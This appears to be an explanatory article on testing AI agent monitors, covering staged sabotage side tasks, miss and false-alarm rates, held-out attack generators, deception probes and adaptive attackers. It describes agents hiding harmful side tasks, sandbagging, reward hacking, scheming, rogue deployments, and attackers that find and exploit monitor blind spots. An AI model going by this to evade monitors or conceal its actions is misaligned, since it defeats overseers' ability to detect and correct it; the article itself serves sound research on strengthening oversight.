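# Testing AI monitors against attackers stronger than any currently available

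## How a monitor is tested, and which attackers are missing from the test

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files, send messages and call other programs, often for hours without a person watching. AI developers use agents in their own work, to write code and run experiments. A monitor is a second system, usually another AI model, that reads the transcript of an agent's run and flags harmful behaviour for a person or another program to examine. The transcript contains the agent's instructions, its messages, the tools it called and the results they returned.

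Developers run monitors because an agent might work against the people who use it. METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), it monitors all the tool-using work the model does for outside customers, alongside a similar system inside the company.

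### What a monitor reads

The agent's actions are the most direct evidence, since any harm has to happen through them. Sometimes they are enough on their own. Deleting a company's backups, for example, looks bad whatever the agent was thinking. Other harmful actions look innocent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research, which a monitor can hardly tell from lack of skill if it sees only the actions.

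Most current models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can show why an agent did something. In almost every setting across the 13 evaluations in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. METR saw a similar effect with GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, as the attacker. Without access to the trace, its monitors caught an average of 52% of the hidden tasks that GPT-5 completed. With access, they caught 80%.

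That advantage lasts only as long as the agent writes down what it is planning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommended monitoring traces but warned that their usefulness "may be fragile". In a later test, OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it from the monitors. The monitors that could see Astra's actions clearly outperformed the one that saw only the trace. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads both the trace and the actions.

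The last source is the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for every word it reads or writes. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of text. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a score. Researchers fit the weights to examples of harmful and harmless behaviour.

Probes need little extra computation because the agent computes its activations anyway. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) estimates that a probe that averages over a whole transcript adds about LH + 2H arithmetic operations, where L is the transcript's length in tokens (word fragments) and H is the number of activations per token. A text monitor with P parameters needs about 2PL operations. With 5,000 activations per token and a monitor of 8 billion parameters, the text monitor needs about three million times as many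 operations as the probe. The saving shrinks or vanishes when a developer has to run another large model just to obtain the activations. *When Do Model Internals Help?* used this setup in one set of tests, where the text monitors were also generally more accurate on complete responses.

In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes beat every text monitor limited to actions, though their false alarms may cause problems in real use. A developer can use both kinds of monitor. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) mentions cascades in which probes that need little compute select cases for more intensive review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of the company's internal system, beneath a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

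### The standard test

A developer wants to know how good a monitor is before an agent does serious harm, so evaluators test the monitor on staged harm. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, which follows 2024 work by Ryan Greenblatt and others. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published results from such tests.

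The evaluators give an agent an ordinary main task, such as reorganising the settings of a cloud computing account. They also give it a harmful side task, such as switching off a login safeguard in the same account, and tell it to hide this from the user. The agent works on both tasks in an isolated environment, where it can't damage real systems. A program or a grading model checks whether the agent completed the side task. The evaluators remove the side-task instruction from the transcript before showing it to the monitor, which has to detect the side task without being told about it. This staged transcript is called an attack, and an attack that the monitor fails to flag is a miss.

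METR's prototype, SHUSHCAST, is a small-scale example of the design. It pairs six main tasks, which take a person between two minutes and several hours, with nine side tasks that take between ten seconds and two hours. Some side tasks are plainly nefarious, such as installing software with a known severe vulnerability, and others are harmless, such as counting the odd numbers in a short list. The harmless ones are still useful because the monitor is meant to notice work that nobody asked for. However, METR acknowledges that an agent can do the counting entirely in its reasoning and write down a single number. A monitor that can't see the reasoning trace then has almost nothing to find, so a miss on such a task is weak evidence about the monitor's judgement.

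Evaluators also have to decide which runs count. METR's main measure is how often, across all runs, the agent both completes the side task and escapes the monitor. Griffin and colleagues count only the runs in which the side task succeeded and measure the share that the monitor missed, which is the miss rate in its usual sense. Because this measure excludes failed attempts, a red team (the people and models who produce attacks) can raise it by deliberately failing whenever an attempt looks likely to be flagged. Griffin and colleagues checked for this and found that the effect on their results was relatively small.

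### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

The miss rate is the share of attacks that a monitor fails to flag. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Evaluators measure the false alarm rate on runs where the agent had only the main task.

Most monitors score each transcript and flag those that score above a threshold the developer picks. In a hypothetical example, two monitors, A and B, read the same 1,000 harmless transcripts and the same 100 attacks.

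| Score | Harmless transcripts (same for A and B) | Attacks, monitor A | Attacks, monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 40 | 20 | 58 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 150 | 10 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 800 | 10 | 10 |

With the threshold at 0.75, both monitors raise false alarms on 10 of 1,000 harmless transcripts, a rate of 1%. Monitor A misses 40% of the attacks and monitor B misses 70%. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.50, the false alarm rate rises to 5%, A's miss rate falls to 20% and B's falls to 12%. Which monitor is better therefore depends on the threshold. At a threshold of zero, both would miss no attacks because they would flag everything, so a miss rate is only meaningful alongside the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate a developer can accept depends on how many transcripts it can review. With 100,000 harmless transcripts a day, a 1% rate means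 1,000 unnecessary reviews and a 5% rate means 5,000.

Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table has 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs. If pairs in the same score band count as half correct, A ranks 91,850 correctly and B ranks 91,860, so both have an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC is good for comparing methods in general but poor for judging one monitor at the threshold where it will run. A developer who can tolerate only 1% false alarms could not tell from these AUROCs that B misses far more attacks than A at that rate.

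SHUSHCAST sets a separate threshold for each pairing of monitor and agent so that the false alarm rate is 5%. For one pairing the threshold was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which shows how little the raw scores mean by themselves. The thresholds are also noisy, because only about six of the 120 harmless runs lie above a 5% cut, and those six determine where it falls. If METR had treated the thresholds as exact, most of its 95% intervals would have been at most about ten percentage points wide. With the uncertainty in the thresholds included, the widest interval was around fifty points. METR says it did not go below 5% because stricter false alarm rates need far more harmless transcripts.

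### How much a number of attacks can show

Suppose a monitor catches all 300 attacks in a test. If the attacks are independent and the monitor's true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^300. For m = 1%, the chance is about 5%, so 1% is roughly the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. In general, if a monitor misses none of n independent attacks, the upper bound is about 3/n. To support a claim that a monitor misses at most one attack in a thousand, evaluators therefore need about 3,000 attacks with no misses.

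The hard part is getting independent results, because red teams usually produce many attacks on each of a few tasks, and attacks on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attacks by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of attacks per task and r measures how strongly results on one task are correlated, from 0 to 1. If a red team makes 300 attacks, 30 on each of ten tasks, and r is a modest 0.2, the divisor is 6.8 and the attacks are worth about 44 independent ones. A monitor that catches all 300 could then still have a miss rate as high as roughly 7%. If all the attacks on a task always succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent results, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises to 26%.

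In one set of 100 attack transcripts from Griffin and colleagues, the monitor missed 22.7%. Treating the transcripts as independent would give a 95% interval of about 15% to 31%. Their calculation, which resamples whole tasks as well as single transcripts, gives about 10% to 37%. The monitor missed 74% of the attacks on one harmful task and none on two others, so the overall miss rate depends a lot on which tasks were in the test. METR resamples individual runs and leaves out the variation from the choice of side tasks, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

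Resampling a set with no misses only produces more sets with no misses, so it can't show how uncertain a clean result is. This is why Griffin and colleagues report some clean results with an interval from 0.0% to 0.0%. One of these covers about 125 successful attacks, for which the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2.4% on the miss rate, even before any allowance for shared tasks.

### The attacker that nobody can run

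All of this concerns attacks that evaluators already have, but a developer wants to measure the risk from attacks nobody has seen. For an agent about to go into use, Griffin and colleagues define this risk as the probability that the monitor fails to flag the transcript containing the agent's first dangerous action. Earlier work, including some of their own, instead estimated how well an agent could evade the monitor if it were trying to, and treated the result as an upper limit on the risk. Evaluators have access to the agent in both cases, but for a more capable future model they have neither the model nor the dangerous action.

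Let p(x) be the probability that a given attacker produces transcript x, and f(x) the probability that the monitor flags it. The miss rate against that attacker is the sum of p(x)(1 − f(x)) over all possible transcripts. A stronger attacker changes p. It may mostly produce transcripts that the test attackers produce rarely or never, and the test did not measure the monitor's performance on those. Ten thousand more attacks from the old attacker would narrow the estimate of the old miss rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, but would not provide an estimate of the miss rate against the stronger attacker.

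"Stronger" also runs together at least four things:

- An attacker may be better at the harmful task itself, so that more of its attempts work.
- It may be better at concealment, so that a working attempt looks more like ordinary activity.
- It may have better information about the monitor: that there is one, what it reads, how it reaches its verdicts.
- It may be able to spend more effort, on preparation or on repeated attempts.

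An agent that is better at the harmful task is not necessarily better at evading the monitor. For example, two agents might each make 100 attempts under the same monitor. The first completes the task 90 times, and the monitor misses 9 of those, a miss rate of 10%. The second completes it 30 times, and the monitor misses 15, a miss rate of 50%. The first agent is three times as good at the task, but the second does more undetected harm.

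Published results also show that an agent can be good at a side task without being good at hiding it. GPT-5, the most capable agent in SHUSHCAST, failed only 9% of its side tasks, yet METR observed that its actions still often looked quite suspicious. In one of its Astra tests, OpenAI asked models to solve hard mathematics problems in secret while doing software work. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed some of the problems that Astra could solve. Astra was better only at solving the problems, not at hiding the work, because a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions detected the secret mathematics every time. In another comparison, a monitor that saw only actions scored better on Astra than on Sol because Astra hid its violation less well.

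What a model is told about monitoring can change how many of its attacks a monitor catches, even if the model itself stays the same. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and measured how many of the successful attacks were caught by a monitor that read its reasoning trace. The monitor caught all of them when OpenAI didn't mention monitoring. The share fell substantially when OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack. Astra's weights were the same throughout, so a miss rate against Astra is meaningful only if the evaluators also state what Astra had been told.

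Effort is the least straightforward of the four. Preparation that the monitor never sees, such as rehearsing against a copy of it and keeping only the best attempt, can only help an attacker. Repeated attempts in live use also increase the risk of being flagged. If a monitor misses 10% of attempts, independently, an attacker that makes five has a 41% chance of getting at least one past it, but only a one in 100,000 chance of getting all five past. Whether persistence helps the attacker depends on what the developer does after the first flag, which a miss rate doesn't measure.

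Evaluators can supply some of this strength themselves by giving a red team full knowledge of the monitor, months of preparation and a stock of good strategies, and by letting people do the parts that current models do badly. It is harder to supply the skill at the task and at concealment that a later model will have on its own, and no test can confirm that evaluators have added enough. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) aims to find scaling laws for monitors, which are regular relations that could be used to predict how well monitoring works as models change. Its SHUSHCAST results place agents on a single scale, the length of the tasks they can complete. That scale mostly tracks the first of the four senses of strength, skill at the task. A forecast from it holds for future attackers only if concealment, information and effort keep the same relation to that skill as they have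 in today's models.

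## Testing on attacks from a source the monitor has not seen

When developers tune a monitor on attacks from a few models, the monitor can learn to recognise those models' habits instead of signs of harm. One model might write long comments in its code, and another might begin every task by listing the files in a folder. Testing on more attacks from the same models won't expose the problem, because those attacks contain the same habits. A future attacker will probably have different ones. Evaluators can imitate an unfamiliar attacker today by withholding one source of attacks while they build the monitor, then testing the monitor on it.

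### Leaving out one generator at a time

An attack generator is the model and procedure that produce the attacks in a test, so one model with two different sets of instructions counts as two generators. Suppose evaluators have K generators and a set of attacks from each. They also have harmless transcripts, some for building the monitor and the rest for testing it. A leave-one-generator-out test has three steps:

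1. Leave out generator i, and build a monitor from the attacks of the other K − 1 generators and the first group of harmless transcripts.
2. Test that monitor on generator i's attacks and the second group of harmless transcripts. Record the score sᵢ, which may be an AUROC or a miss rate at a fixed threshold.
3. Repeat for every generator, which means building K monitors.

The evaluators then report the mean of the K scores, the lowest score, and the average gap between these scores and those from a random split. To get the random-split scores, they build one more monitor from a random portion of the attacks from all K generators and test it on the rest. If rᵢ is that monitor's AUROC on generator i's attacks and sᵢ is the score with generator i left out, the average gap is the mean of rᵢ − sᵢ over the K generators.

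In tests of agent monitors, the harmless transcripts also come from particular models, so they need the same care. If they all come from familiar models and the attacks come from an unfamiliar one, a monitor that flags anything unfamiliar will score well, even though it would also flag the unfamiliar model's harmless work. Evaluators can avoid this by also holding out generator i's harmless runs and including them in the test.

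Some tests withhold the monitor instead of the attack generator. Griffin and colleagues developed their attacks against proxy monitors and then scored them on a separate target monitor. This shows whether attacks still work on a new monitor, while leave-one-generator-out tests whether a monitor can detect attacks from a generator it has not seen.

### What the scores look like with seven generators

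Researchers who build detectors for AI-made images and video have the same problem, because people keep releasing new generators. Their results show how the protocol works in practice.

*PulseGuard* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) describes a system meant to detect fake videos of people talking. A real person's skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat. The system extracts a pulse-like waveform from the face and passes it to a small neural network, which scores the video as real or fake. The paper did not establish that the useful part of the signal comes from the heartbeat, but the test protocol doesn't depend on that. The fake videos came from seven generators. Harraq and Aldwairi trained the network on videos of 41 people and evaluated it on videos of 18 others, first with all seven generators in the training data and then with each one left out in turn.

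| Generator | AUROC with all seven in training | AUROC when left out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SadTalker | 0.890 | 0.863 | 0.026 |
| EDTalk | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.051 |
| AniTalker | 0.866 | 0.843 | 0.024 |
| FLOAT | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.020 |
| Real3DPortrait | 0.937 | 0.730 | 0.206 |
| EchoMimic | 0.758 | 0.656 | 0.102 |
| IP-LAP | 0.617 | 0.567 | 0.051 |
| Mean | 0.823 | 0.754 | 0.069 |

The modest mean loss hides a large loss on Real3DPortrait, which alone accounts for over 40% of the total. The detector does worst on IP-LAP, where it is little better than guessing. If its threshold is set so that the two error rates are equal, it misses 45.6% of the fakes and flags 45.6% of the real videos as fake.

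The scores in the first column don't predict the losses well. Real3DPortrait was the easiest generator to detect when the network had trained on it, but it had the largest loss when the network hadn't. FLOAT was among the harder generators to detect and had almost no loss. Harraq and Aldwairi conclude that the detector relies on both a shared signal, which carries over to new generators, and artefacts of particular generators, which don't. A monitor's very low miss rate against a familiar attacker may likewise depend on a quirk that the next attacker lacks.

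Seven generators are also a small sample. When Harraq and Aldwairi retrained the network with different random seeds, the scores for each left-out generator varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.038. But variation across seeds doesn't show how much a new generator would differ from these seven. The seven left-out scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11. If they were a random sample from a normally distributed population of generators, a 95% prediction interval for an eighth would run from about 0.46 to the maximum of 1. The results are therefore consistent with anything from guessing to perfect detection on the next generator, however many videos each of the seven contributes.

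### Leaving out several generators

When evaluators leave out one generator from a large pool, the monitor still trains on attacks from all the others. A developer with attacks from only two or three models has fewer sources to train on. Evaluators can simulate that situation by leaving out most of the pool at once.

In *UniGADD*, Tomczyk, Aghasanli and Angelov (2026) tested a detector of AI-made images on image generators it had not seen. They had 16 generators, eight generative adversarial networks and eight diffusion models. They withheld from 3 to 13 generators at a time, made ten random selections for each number, and averaged the results. Their measure is the average of the share of fake images caught and the share of real images passed, so guessing scores 50%.

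| Generators left out, of 16 | Accuracy on included generators | Accuracy on left-out generators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.29% | 85.53% |
| 3 | 94.20% | 86.04% |
| 5 | 93.79% | 87.42% |
| 7 | 93.00% | 89.46% |
| 9 | 91.94% | 83.30% |
| 11 | 90.87% | 84.63% |
| 13 | 91.01% | 70.95% |

Accuracy on the left-out generators doesn't fall steadily as more are left out. It is highest with seven left out, which is odd if less training data makes the task harder. With ten selections per row, the result probably depends a lot on which generators were left out. One of the older detectors in the comparison shows an even odder pattern, scoring 73.64% with one generator left out and 86.79% with three. An appendix test with the same number of image clusters as the main experiment gives only 54.0% on unseen generators, which is another reason for caution. I would put little weight on differences of a few points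 between rows.

The drop in the last row is more convincing, because all five detectors lost accuracy when the number of generators left out rose from 11 to 13. With 13 left out, only three generators remain for training, and in about one in five random selections all three would come from the same family. Tests of agent monitors are often closer to this row than to the top one, and two of the studies described below used attacks from only three agent models.

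### Leaving out a dataset or a type of attack

Attacks from a single generator can still differ in format, subject and labelling. Evaluators test how a monitor handles these differences by holding out a whole dataset.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran this kind of test on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or instructions hidden in an email that an agent will read. Fomin gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the prompts were split at random into training and test sets, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead left one dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, after merging two datasets that were nearly identical, the AUROC fell to 0.912. This means the share of pairs of a malicious and a benign prompt that the probe ranked in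 the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, AUROC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

A likely reason is that the probes partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could classify these prompts correctly by recognising their source. A separate classifier identified the source from the same activations 89.1% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts. Fomin also took a related classifier and deleted 14 features that looked like shortcuts, and its AUROC hardly changed. Seven standard remedies for this kind of problem changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

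Part of the gap may come from how Fomin combined the scores. The overall AUROC pools the outputs of 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. A developer deploying a probe would face a similar problem, though, because it must choose a threshold before seeing the new material.

Leaving out a type of attack is a stricter test than leaving out a dataset. Fomin had two datasets of plainly harmful requests. When one was left out of training at a time, the probe could still learn from the other, and it classified 71.1% of these requests correctly. With both left out, accuracy fell to 44.6%. For jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), leaving out the whole type instead of one dataset at a time lowered accuracy by only one point.

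Anthropic found that lie detectors fine-tuned on half the types of lie in a dataset reached an AUROC of 0.95 on those types but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half. Larger models that were simply told to look for lies often did better than the fine-tuned detectors.

### Monitors tuned on invented attacks

Nobody has a supply of real attacks by misaligned agents, so developers may have to build monitors using only invented ones. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues tested this approach in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026). They wrote a description of scheming, in which an AI deceives people about its actions while pursuing misaligned goals, and used language models to produce 2,000 transcripts, half with scheming and half without. The STRIDE pipeline generated each transcript in a single response, then revised it to look more realistic. In the Gloom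 pipeline, one model played the agent while another made up the results of its tool calls.

The monitors were language models with written instructions, and they saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning traces. Storf and colleagues tried 15 sets of instructions with each of three models and chose the combinations that did best on the invented transcripts. They then tested these monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working with real code and tools in five other environments. A program checked whether each harmful side task had succeeded, and the evaluators discarded the 49% of attack runs in which the task failed.

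Each monitor's score is the average share of attacks it caught over false alarm rates from 0% to 20%. Random guessing would score 0.1 and a perfect monitor would score 1. The monitor chosen with Gloom scored 0.853 and the one chosen with STRIDE scored 0.866. These are good results, but most of the range allows many false alarms. Rates below 1% make up only a twentieth of it, so in principle a monitor could score 0.866 while catching no attacks at those rates.

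Performance seems to have dropped little in the move from invented to realistic transcripts. Storf and colleagues also tuned a monitor on 1,000 separate transcripts from the test environments, and it scored only 0.81. This suggests that unfamiliar data was not the main limit on performance, though it doesn't show that invented transcripts are better, because they did less tuning in that comparison and used only some of the environments. More elaborate tuning on the invented transcripts rarely helped and sometimes lowered the test score. The likely explanation is that a monitor with general instructions depends much less on the tuning data than a probe, whose weights all come from that data.

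*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* describes a related test that withheld a type of behaviour. The developers tuned monitors to detect sabotage and then tested them on reward hacking in coding tasks, where an agent cheats on the measure of success. The best monitor's AUROC was 0.993 on the tuning data and 0.939 on the test, according to the project's summary. The developers' first prompt had scored 0.935 on the same test, so nearly all the apparent gain from tuning disappeared on the new behaviour. Language models also helped to label the transcripts, which is somewhat circular, as one reader pointed out, because a monitor will tend to agree with labels from a similar monitor.

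Neither study fully kept the models that generated its test transcripts out of its tuning data. In *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, the same three agent models produced the tuning and test transcripts. In the work of Storf and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the STRIDE transcripts and was also one of the three agents in the test and one of the three candidate monitors. Both results are evidence that monitors can cope with new environments or behaviours, but they are weaker evidence about new attackers.

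### Deception probes on new datasets

Probes for deception have given both very good and very bad results on new data. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive responses from Llama-3.3-70B. It then tested them on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming in a safety evaluation (sandbagging). *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

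Results were very different for five smaller open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one of three Apollo datasets (roleplaying, insider trading or sandbagging) and tested on the other two, for a total of 30 tests. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 on the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

An average near 0.5 can include scores well below it. Probes trained on roleplaying scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, which means they usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Reversing the rankings would turn 0.157 into 0.843, but a developer would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to do this, and it wouldn't have these for a future attacker.

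The large model had written all the responses, so the generator stayed the same and a change of dataset was enough to make the probes fail. The difference in format may explain much of this, since the roleplaying data consists of free dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. The small models only read text that they had not written, so the result doesn't contradict Apollo's findings on the 70-billion-parameter model.

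Some evidence suggests that better methods can reduce the loss. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* restricted probes on Llama-3.1-8B to a few principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. On three unseen deception datasets, these probes did nearly as well as probes trained directly on the new data. The activations evidently contained the useful information, but a developer still has to choose the right components without seeing the new dataset. A language model found some of them by judging what each component represented.

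*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) reports that probes designed for particular types of deception raised AUROC by 0.108 on average across ten datasets, while a single probe for all types raised it by only 0.032. However, choosing the right specialised probe requires knowing what kind of deception to expect.

### Training on one attacker and testing on others

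Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026) provide the most direct evidence about new attackers in *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, another study connected with Apollo. They trained an attacker model to conceal scheming from a monitor, then trained the monitor to detect the scheming it had missed. To test the result, they asked six other models to rewrite transcripts that both the original and the retrained monitor had flagged, with the aim of getting them past the monitor. A rewrite counted as a miss if the monitor classified it as harmless.

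The retrained monitor was substantially harder for these models to deceive than the original, and modestly better at detecting scheming in general, including on unfamiliar kinds of data. Merkelbach and Hobbhahn trained against one attacker and tested on six, which is in one respect more demanding than a leave-one-generator-out test, where the monitor trains on all the generators except one.

Three features of the design limit the conclusions that can be drawn from it. Merkelbach and Hobbhahn trained their attacker from Qwen3-235B, one of the six models, so only the other five come from a different line. All six were instructed to evade the monitor but not trained to do so, so they may have been less skilled at evasion than the attacker used in training. Finally, the test compares two monitors and shows that the retrained one improved, but it doesn't measure how much better that monitor does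 against the attacker it trained on than against new ones. That would require comparing its miss rates on the two.

### What counts as unseen for a prompted monitor

A probe has a training set, so leaving out a generator means excluding its attacks from that set. Many monitors are ordinary language models with written instructions, and developers never train them on attacks. But developers still use attacks they have seen to choose the model, word the instructions, select examples and set the threshold.

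The choice of instructions can greatly change a monitor's results. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four different sets of instructions for detecting malicious text hidden in other material. It caught 11% of the cases with one set and 93% with another, but its false alarm rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. If a developer picks the instructions by looking at results on generator i, generator i no longer counts as unseen.

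Choosing the best of many candidates also makes the winner look better than it is. Storf and colleagues had 45 candidate monitors, built from 15 prompts and three models. If all 45 had a true miss rate of 15%, and each were tested on 100 independent attacks with errors unrelated to the others', the luckiest would appear to miss only about 8% on average. Real candidates make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect. Storf and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing monitors on the invented transcripts and testing them on the realistic ones.

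A proper leave-one-generator-out test of a prompted monitor therefore repeats the whole selection K times, leaving out a different generator each time. If the developer changes the instructions in response to the result, the next test needs a new generator.

The threshold also needs to be tested on data from a source left out of training. One of Fomin's datasets consisted of ordinary company emails. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other emails from the same collection, and 17.4% at the same threshold when the collection was left out. A developer that had planned its reviews around the lower rate would receive about 20 times as many false alarms as it expected.

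The language model behind the monitor may have originally been trained on published attack datasets, or on papers describing them. Developers can't easily remove this exposure, but they can avoid the problem by testing with new, unpublished attacks.

### How information leaks between the two sides

Even when evaluators leave out a generator correctly, the remaining data may contain something closely related to it, which could make it easier to detect. This is a reason to doubt a good result. The image generators in UniGADD included Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, two versions of the same system. When Tomczyk and colleagues left out one, the other stayed in the training data. Version 1.4 still had the lowest accuracy of all 16 generators, at 74.25%, so training on a related generator doesn't guarantee a good result.

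Agent models can be related because they were trained from the same base model or learned from each other's outputs. The safest approach is to leave a whole family of related models out of the monitor's training data. Evaluators also need to use different harmful side tasks in the training and test sets, because otherwise the monitor may recognise the task and not the attacker's way of carrying it out. Harraq and Aldwairi took the equivalent precaution with people by keeping all the videos of any one person on the same side of the split.

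A shortcut that all the generators share is harder to find, because it remains in the training data whichever generator the evaluators leave out. In the PulseGuard data, every real video ran at 30 frames per second and every fake at 24 or 25. A detector could in principle have used the frame rate alone, and the leave-one-generator-out scores could not have ruled this out, because the shortcut would have worked just as well on the left-out generator. Harraq and Aldwairi checked by converting all the videos to 30 frames per second. The overall AUROC rose from 0.822 to 0.846, so the frame-rate difference had not been inflating their results.

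Staged attacks by agents can also share artefacts of this sort. Griffin and colleagues mention agents reasoning about a "side task" that does not appear in the instructions shown to the monitor. Generators given their harmful goal in the same way may all leave this trace, but an agent with a goal of its own would not.

Duplicates are easier to deal with. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless. Fomin also suggests training a classifier to identify which dataset an item came from. If the classifier succeeds, the monitor has a shortcut, although it may not use it.

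### Why a stronger attacker is not just another generator

Once these problems are under control, the mean score is a reasonable estimate of how well a monitor will do on another generator of the same kind. It probably slightly underestimates the finished monitor's performance, because that monitor can learn from all K generators, while each test monitor learned from only K − 1.

If the K generators in a test and the next one are all equally likely to be the hardest, the chance that the monitor does worse on the next one than its worst score in the test is 1/(K + 1). This chance is one in eight with PulseGuard's seven generators and one in four with three agent models. Evaluators would need 19 generators to reduce it to 5% and 99 to reduce it to 1%. A group of closely related models counts as fewer generators than it contains.

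That calculation treats the next generator as a random draw from the same population as the K generators. A stronger attacker is not a random draw, because it has an ability that none of the K generators has. If ability affects how hard attacks are to detect, the stronger attacker is not equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

The protocol's summary figures also omit how the miss rate changes with capability, which would help predict how the monitor would do against a stronger agent. Suppose evaluators arrange six agents from least to most capable, and the miss rates with each one left out are 4%, 5%, 5%, 7%, 9% and 12%. The mean is 7% and the worst is 12%, and both would be the same if the rates came in the order 9%, 5%, 12%, 4%, 7% and 5%. Only the first order gives any reason to expect that a more capable agent would evade the monitor more than 12% of the time.

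Evaluators can keep some of this information by leaving out only the most capable generator and building the monitor on the weaker ones. This resembles the real problem more closely than the other rounds do, but it gives a single score, which mixes the effect of ability with the effects of that model's other traits. In PulseGuard, the loss for Real3DPortrait was ten times the loss for FLOAT, and the results do not link the difference to how advanced either generator is. A developer that saw a similar loss on its strongest agent could not tell whether the next agent would cause a larger one. The loss could even be smaller if the next agent hid its actions as poorly as GPT-6 Astra did in one of OpenAI's comparisons with the less capable Sol.

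## Attackers that adapt to the monitor

A leave-one-generator-out test uses an attacker that the monitor wasn't trained on. The attacker has no information about the monitor, so it would produce the same attacks against any monitor. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the monitor, or feedback from it or a substitute, to find attacks that the monitor is likely to miss.

In a hypothetical example, a monitor has one blind spot, and each of ten unrelated models happens to hit it in 1% of its attacks. An eleventh model would probably do the same, so a leave-one-generator-out test correctly predicts a miss rate of about 1%. An adaptive attacker that discovers the blind spot can aim for it every time, which raises the miss rate to nearly 100% even if the attacker is no better at the harmful task than the other models.

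*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model (a statement of what the attacker may know and do). So if a developer changes the monitor in response to an attack, that attack is no longer adaptive, and the red team has to start again on the new version.

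Let m(a) be the miss rate of attack generator a against a fixed monitor, and let A be the set of generators an attacker could build with a given amount of knowledge and effort. A test on an unseen generator measures m(a) for a generator that somebody picked without regard to the monitor. An adaptive test searches A for the generator with the highest m(a). The search may overlook the best one, so its result is a lower bound on the maximum over A, apart from sampling error. More knowledge or effort adds generators to A, which can't lower the maximum. So, as Athalye and colleagues observe, one working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, while the defender has to show that no attack works.

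### What the attacker knows and how much effort it spends

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) sorts attackers by what they know about a detector. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know the detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, but has no access to the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the detector's internal parameters. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), also uses attackers' knowledge to classify attacks on machine learning, along with their goals and capabilities.

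An attacker that knows more can ignore the extra information, so it should do at least as well as one that knows less. Athalye and colleagues use this to check the test of a defence. If attacks without access to the defence's internals do better than attacks with access, the attacks with access were poor, and their failure is not evidence that the defence is strong.

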